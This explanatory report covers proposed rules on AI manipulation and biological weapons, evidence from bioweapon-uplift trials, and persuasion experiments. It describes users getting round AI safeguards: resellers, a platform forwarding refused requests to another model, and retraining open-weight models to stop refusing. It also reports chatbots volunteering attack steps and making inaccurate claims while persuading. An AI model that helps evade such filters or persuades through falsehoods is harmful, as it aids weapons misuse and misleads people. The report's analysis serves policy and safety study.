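# Restricting AI from manipulation and biological weapons development: the proposals, the definitions and the case for targeted rules

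## What do the proposals ask for, and why are these two harms treated together?

The proposals are laws, bills and company policies that aim to keep AI systems from manipulating people or helping someone turn a disease or toxin into a weapon. Manipulation roughly means influencing people in ways that bypass or impair their ability to decide for themselves, though lawyers and researchers dispute the exact definition. European law already bans some manipulative AI systems, and several US states have passed their own AI laws. Members of Congress have also written bills, but none had become law by early December 2026.

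Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, made one of the plainest demands on September 10, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had just reported closing accounts that people had used for research on dangerous pathogens. Casar replied on social media that the country was counting on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Congress, he wrote, should "BAN catastrophic AI uses like creating biological or nuclear weapons," according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. But the people described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant any harm, so a law against creating biological weapons would not obviously have covered any of them.

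In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, he said AI systems at the time could not yet do this and called it a "medium-term" risk. The subcommittee's chair said he wanted to use the hearing to write laws.

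### Why a single use is hard to ban

The word "uses" in Casar's post is difficult because chatbots run on general-purpose AI models, which people can put to many tasks that the developer did not individually choose. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many other products. The Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical example.

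In a speech covered by IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, Senator Bernie Sanders compared AI with unsafe toys, which would draw immediate scrutiny. The comparison works as a complaint about missing oversight but is less helpful for drafting a ban. An inspector can tell a toymaker to leave out lead paint, but a general-purpose model has no weapons part to leave out. The knowledge of biology and skill at planning experiments that let it help with a weapon are largely the same ones that let it help with a vaccine. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Persuasion has the same problem, because a model that can persuade a smoker to quit can probably also persuade a lonely pensioner to hand over his savings.

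To enforce a ban on one use, the developer has to train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Each method needs a line between permitted and forbidden help, and any line will restrict some honest researchers and miss some dishonest ones.

Two kinds of model make this even harder. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer can't cut off these users by closing an account, and they can try to train the model to stop refusing requests. Developers train biological design models on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins or DNA sequences. A law written with chatbots in mind may not cover these specialist tools.

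### Four places where a rule can apply

A legislature can regulate what the user does, how the product behaves, what the developer does before and after release, or the physical materials that a weapon requires.

Casar's words, taken literally, concern the user. For example, a law could make it a crime to use an AI system to plan a biological attack. On its own, such a law would add little, because developing a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons also define what is prohibited by the person's purpose. Under the general purpose criterion (a legal term unrelated to general-purpose models), an item is prohibited because of what someone intends to do with it, even if it isn't on any list. This approach adapts well to new technology, but it depends on someone discovering the intention in time.

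Rules about the product avoid the question of intention. If a law requires a chatbot to remind its user every few hours that it is a machine, an official can check by opening the chatbot and waiting for the reminder. The EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques also applies to products, though it would be much harder to check. Members of Congress have proposed a different sort of product rule, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep a means of shutting down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

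Most of the recent American bills put duties on the developer. Before release, a company might have to test its model for uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. (Anthropic's misuse report uses the word for the extra harm done with AI compared with without it.) After release, the company might have to report incidents or submit to audits. A looser version is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In September 2026 a group of senators was debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The company picks the precautions, and an official or a court decides afterwards whether they were good enough. Legislators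 like this approach because they don't have to predict the technology. Companies tend to dislike it because they don't learn what the law required until someone accuses them of breaking it.

The remaining controls apply to laboratory supplies. In gene synthesis screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the order and the customer before shipping. The White House issued a national policy on this screening on November 5, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily to AI developers.

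A rule there makes sense because someone still has to physically make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works. A check on materials can therefore catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight one. But the policy's purchasing rule applies only to people with federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Earlier in the year, a group of researchers, AI companies and biotechnology firms had asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

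Once a model has produced the words, manipulation has no later step like a DNA order at which a supplier could stop it. Nobody needs to buy a controlled material to deceive a voter or to keep a teenager talking until three in the morning. Legislators therefore have one fewer place to intervene, and must rely more on rules for users, products and developers.

### Why the two harms appear together

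Despite that difference, the two harms appear together, mostly in documents about the most capable models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice gives them a way to comply. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call the code voluntary. The chapter concerns only the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers who follow it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers the same four, according to the Congressional Research Service.

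Grouping the two harms makes some sense for someone testing a model. Both dangers grow out of general ability, so both may increase when a company trains a stronger model for ordinary reasons. Testers can also look for both before release, by measuring how much the model helps a novice with a biology task or how far it shifts people's opinions. Both fears are also partly about how many people could cause harm, since one person with an AI subscription might be able to do work that used to need a trained specialist or a team of paid propagandists.

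The policy framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 leaves manipulation off the list. Its four categories are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development.

The code also defines manipulation more narrowly than everyday usage does. Its definition, quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), refers to distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, wanted the list of risks to include concrete threats to elections, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. A chatbot that flatters one unhappy user into depending on it would be hard to fit under the code's definition, although such cases are a large part of what worries parents and state legislators.

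The two harms differ in ways that matter for law. A biological attack would be rare, physical and possibly enormous, while manipulation is common, psychological and often gradual. Anthropic's misuse report describes five cases of worrying biological research in which the company could show no intent to harm and, among its other cases, a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people. The apps' victims can complain to the police, and investigators can add up the losses. With a biological weapon, a government cannot sensibly wait for victims, so it has to act on tests and expert judgement about an event that has not happened. It may therefore overreact, and nobody can easily prove afterwards that the rule was needed. With gradual manipulation, there may be millions of conversations and still no agreement about which of them did damage, or whether the user would have made the same decision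 anyway.

### What "targeted" can mean

Many people who want limited regulation ask for targeted rules. "Targeted" has at least three senses, and people in the debate switch between them without saying so.

A rule can target specific harms. Senator Amy Klobuchar's planned bill, which the Republican Ted Cruz has supported, targets nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is more specific. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading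 its developer's controls. Harms that a law lists by name are called enumerated risks, and the law's duties apply only to them. Recent American laws and bills define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of harm that exceeds a set number of casualties or amount of damage and arises in ways the text lists.

Targeting by actor means limiting who must obey a rule. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reports, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are usually called frontier developers, but each law sets its own threshold of computing power, revenue or spending. A rule can also apply to just one of the steps that lead to a harm, as gene synthesis screening does.

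A rule can be narrow in one respect, such as the harms it covers, and broad in another, such as whom it binds. Casar's ban on weapons-related uses of AI names specific harms but, read literally, would bind every developer and user in the country. The FRONTIER Act binds a handful of companies but gives them fairly broad duties. A company and a campaigner who both say they favour targeted rules may therefore agree on very little.

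Besides banning certain uses, Casar wants to prohibit "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, a plan he proposed with Sanders. But he has stressed, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, that he does not want to halt all AI development. Common Dreams cited a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which 68% of likely voters backed the plan.

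### Where matters stand in December 2026

Europe has gone furthest. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its prohibitions, including the one on manipulative techniques, took effect six months later. The Act also has specific rules for general-purpose models, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD. Those rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act handles the two harms by different means, since none of its outright bans concerns biological weapons, which come under the duties it places on developers.

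In the United States, the states have acted first. CCIA, an industry association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The count covers AI legislation in general, and CCIA has a motive to make the number look high because it opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state rules. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over CCIA's objections. Colorado instead replaced its 2024 act with a lighter one based on notices to consumers.

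Congress has passed no general AI law. Much of the debate there is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order is not a statute. Neither were the administration's other attempts to override state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban in January. Cruz told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, that he hoped the parties could find common ground on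 catastrophic risk. But Trump can still veto bills, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation.

At a panel in Washington on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, suggested leaving children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and giving the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under his plan, the states would handle most of what people call manipulation, and Congress would handle biological weapons.

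## How much do AI systems help someone make a biological weapon?

If Congress is to handle the issue of biological weapons, as Fiefia suggested, it needs to know whether AI makes them noticeably easier to build. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, so past attacks can't show whether it does.

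The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have given AI models written tests in virology, and have watched beginners attempt laboratory work with and without a chatbot. AI companies have assessed their own models, and in September 2026 Anthropic described what some working scientists had been asking Claude to do. The results are mixed. Models beat most experts on written tests, and beginners score much higher when they use them. But in a large laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

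### From wanting a weapon to having one

Someone who wants a biological weapon has to choose a disease or toxin, obtain or make it, produce enough, keep it potent, and spread it so that people fall ill. They also have to avoid poisoning themselves or attracting police attention. Failure at any stage usually leaves them without a weapon.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must complete five stages and has a 50% chance at each. The whole plan would succeed about 3% of the time. An AI model that made one stage certain would raise that only to about 6%, because the other four would be as hard as before. A model that raised the chance at every stage to 70% would bring the total to about 17%. So a model that is very helpful at one stage may matter less than one that is fairly helpful at all of them.

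Some of this work mainly requires information, which is easy to find. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that an attacker usually lacks tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Instructions are less of an obstacle, since scientists published procedures for most of the relevant techniques long ago. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where beginners learn by watching an experienced person and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. A chatbot can describe the movement and comment on a photograph of the result, but it can't physically guide the student.

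The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult had earlier spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, and it largely escaped police attention. Its members released what they had made several times in and around Tokyo but caused no known deaths. One release used a harmless strain of the bacterium they wanted.

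Aum's failure shows that money and a science degree aren't enough to make a biological weapon. Its implications for AI are less clear. The members lacked practice, which a chatbot could not have given them, but they also made mistakes that a well-informed adviser might have caught, and spreading a harmless variety looks at least partly like one of these. Aum is also only one case, from a time when genetic data and laboratory equipment were much harder to get.

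### What the models know

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, so they come closer to testing practical knowledge than a school exam. About three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models in that comparison scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

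By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But METR notes that it remained unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work they couldn't do before.

Some experts have found conversations with chatbots more alarming than test scores. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot that volunteered extra steps in a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

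Relman's account is worth taking seriously because he has the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. But that expertise makes it hard to generalise from his experience, since a microbiologist knows what to ask and which replies to ignore. His account is also limited because nobody tried to carry out the chatbot's plan.

### What beginners can do with a chatbot

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI helps beginners, using 57 participants and eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants worked with either several leading models or only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

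Access to AI had a large effect, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. On the virology test, beginners with AI scored about 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for beginners with only the internet.

The comparison with experts may make the beginners look slightly better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues. The models also often did better alone than when a beginner was using them.

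AI made no clear difference on one task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suspect this removed the main advantage of having AI, which was finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is only suggestive.

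All of this work was done on a screen, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

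A random draw put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants' only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots. They were given a set of goals, a stocked laboratory and an inventory, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

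The tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, and three of them formed a core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that this comparison is poor evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

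Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval extends from a chance about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high, so it includes the possibility of no effect, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

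The data fit a modest benefit and don't exclude a doubling, but they make a fivefold or tenfold improvement very unlikely. This applies only to the beginners, tasks and models in the study. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves somewhat less trust than a planned one. The gains didn't multiply from task to task, as they did in the five-stage illustration. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, with a similarly wide range.

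The AI group did get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was larger and statistically significant. AI may therefore affect how many people get started on this kind of work more than how many finish it, at least within eight weeks.

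### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A lack of tacit knowledge partly explains the low success rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, presumably because it's easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

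But the chatbots also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

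Predicting the results of the next trial depends on knowing why the beginners failed. A more knowledgeable model would help only a little if they lacked manual skill, but a better model could remove the problem within months if they failed because the chatbot told them to use the wrong ingredients. Both kinds of failure occurred in the trial. Models did fairly well at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently made errors in a task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences.

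The cell-growing results also count against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at the task without a mentor, although experts had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from one.

In other respects the trial was much easier than making a weapon. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one project or work in secret. But they could work only during the sessions, while a determined attacker might keep trying for years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

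### What the developers have found

Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than having observed a model give such help. When Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that year, it called the decision precautionary.

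Anthropic's own trials also found uplift on written tasks but not in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies on human participants, lists an Anthropic trial in which Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and the smaller Sonnet 4 gave 1.70 times. It also lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants.

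By September 2026 Anthropic had become less confident. In its misuse report, it says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models. Anthropic doesn't claim to have shown that the current models reach that level. Its concern here is with trained scientists, whereas most of the trials involve beginners.

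OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test GPT-5's ideas in a laboratory. They had the model improve a standard procedure over several rounds of experiments. This kind of evaluation measures the quality of a model's ideas but doesn't show whether a beginner could carry them out.

The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent, small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work, and graders checked their plans against 14 things a workable plan would need. The company acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, and says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

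Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rather than with the internet. This makes sense for testing whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but it doesn't measure how large that danger is. If every developer compares its new model with the last one released, each small increase could look acceptable while the total keeps growing.

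Developers also have mixed motives. A finding of danger can delay a product, but it can also advertise the product's power or support rules the company already favours. Developers have the best access to their newest models, so outsiders can't ignore what they report. Their findings would be easier to rely on if independent researchers could repeat the tests.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

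The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involve people who were already doing scientific research. They used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and several hid their location through resellers or other means.

In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which would alter a mosquito-borne virus to give it new or stronger properties. The scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and, when Claude refused a request, sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

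Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the conversations took place on weaker models. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.

The filters blocked almost nothing in the other three projects. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated purpose was to weaken a virus. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop beginners from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the filter didn't cover this research.

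Some of the coverage overstated the evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

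Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to certain states routinely get around its controls, and says they don't show that an attack is near. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases show that trained scientists value these models enough to go to some trouble to get access to them. We can't tell how much the models helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of desk work, but the experiments still take just as long. These researchers also had institutional support, so their cases are weak evidence about the untrained person acting alone whom Amodei described to senators in 2023.

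### How large is the risk?

Sceptics such as Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, argue that the physical work is the real barrier to making a biological weapon, and many biologists would agree. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is much more complicated than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Attacks are also rare for reasons unrelated to chatbots. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon.

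Amodei draws a more worrying conclusion from the same fact. If safety depends on people rarely having both the motive and the skill, an AI system that supplies the skill could remove much of the protection. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, also rejects the idea that a chatbot is only a faster search engine. He told Transformer that getting all the information in one answer is very different from trying, and probably failing, to collect the pieces yourself. The computer-based trial supports him on this point, but the laboratory trial offers much less support.

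People who fear a larger risk also reply, fairly, that trials lag behind the models. Most of Hong and colleagues' trial took place before GPT-5 came out, the results appeared six months after the last session, and companies have since released several stronger models. The present effect is therefore unknown, but that doesn't mean it has become large. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups and expected a benefit from AI that didn't appear. Anyone who now relies on test scores alone to predict a jump in uplift could be making the same mistake.

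The bigger gap in the evidence is probably how much AI would help people with some training, which a trial of 153 novices can't measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A scientist from a neighbouring field already knows how to do laboratory work and can spot some of the bad advice that defeated the beginners. Such scientists are far fewer than beginners, but each needs much less help.

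The amount of uplift that should worry a legislature also depends on the size of the possible harm. If an attack could kill millions of people, even a small increase in a tiny probability might justify a precaution. But that argument alone would also justify restricting textbooks, or YouTube, which the novices found more useful than any chatbot, so supporters of a rule still need to show what AI adds and how much legitimate research the rule would obstruct. The current evidence is good enough to justify precautions that impose a fairly small burden and target the most dangerous kinds of help, but it doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot can now build a biological weapon.

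## How well do AI systems manipulate people, and what harm follows?

Researchers can test how well AI systems manipulate people on tens of thousands of volunteers, whereas they have to estimate the risk of a biological attack using AI because nobody has yet carried one out. But most of the manipulation experiments measure persuasion, which is legal, common and often good for the listener.

Whether AI systems persuade people, manipulate them or harm them are three separate questions, though people in the debate often treat them as one. An AI system can do any of these without the others. A chatbot that gets someone to wear a bicycle helmet by quoting accurate accident figures has persuaded without manipulating. A chatbot message that begs a user not to log off is an attempt to manipulate her, even if she leaves at once. People can also lose money by following honest advice, so harm doesn't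 prove manipulation.

Strong evidence shows that AI systems can persuade people. Experiments also show that models use manipulative tactics, especially when instructed to, but these tactics don't reliably change more minds than ordinary argument does. Evidence of serious harm comes mostly from surveys and individual cases, which rarely show how much of the harm AI caused.

### How a persuasion experiment works

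Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a sugar tax. They ask volunteers to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some volunteers to chat with a chatbot that argues for the tax, and the rest to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. If the first group averages 58 and the second 48, the conversation had an effect of 10 percentage points.

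The second group shows how much people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and stubbornness, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because the researchers can adjust for each person's starting view.

Researchers can also change the comparison. If the second group reads a short persuasive text, the experiment shows how much more persuasive a conversation is than a text. If the second group talks to a human persuader, it shows whether AI is more persuasive than a person.

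With a 10-point effect, everyone may have moved a little or a few people a lot, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The score also doesn't show whether the persuasion was honest, because a ten-point move counts the same whether the person heard good evidence or a lie. The volunteers are also paid to stay and talk, while at home many of them would close the chat window.

### Why chatbots persuade

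In the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%.

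The experiments gave little support to the common fear that an AI system could study someone's personality and exploit their weak points. Telling the model about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

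Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it had instructions to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers used an AI system to check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

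Lying may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims in a few minutes. A lawyer might therefore find no intent to deceive, even though the listener comes away with false beliefs.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among a chatbot's possible answers. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add only 1.6 points. A rule that applies only to developers of the largest models could therefore fail to cover some very persuasive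 ones.

### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 6,923 people as the audience for four experiments and didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues.

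| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The returning debaters, after coaching | Practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
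| AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The AI models wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Listeners were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. This weakens the argument that the public can protect itself by listening critically.

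The chatbot's lead over human persuaders may be smaller outside the experiment. Everyone communicated by text, which suits a chatbot, and nobody could paste in prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than someone's sister or doctor.

### From opinions to behaviour

In the last of the four experiments, professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, although few people would call these extra donations a harm.

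In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies the researchers compared. The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI was often getting sympathisers to act. The researchers had only 15 experimental conditions to compare in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between opinion and action. Even so, a shift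 in opinion is poor evidence that behaviour will shift by a similar amount.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the audience from the debating and canvassing experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

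Smaller effects take more participants to detect. If people's answers vary by the same amount, the number needed grows with the square of the reduction in the effect. An effect of 1.9 points is about 6.8 times smaller than one of 12.9, so researchers would need roughly 46 times as many people to detect it equally reliably. Over several months, some participants also drop out, and news and family arguments may change the views of those who remain.

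Changes in behaviour are harder to measure than changes in opinion. Researchers can quickly ask people what they think, but they can't easily observe how someone votes, and they may wait years for a participant to move her savings or leave her husband. People usually have several reasons for such decisions, which makes it hard to isolate an AI system's influence. Failing to find a lasting change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that none occurred.

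Each of these figures also measures the effect of one conversation, or at most a few. Many people talk to a chatbot every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Testing for manipulation directly

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They treat manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and they distinguish the wrong done by the attempt (process harm) from any bad result (outcome harm). By this definition, someone who sees through a manipulative message has still suffered process harm.

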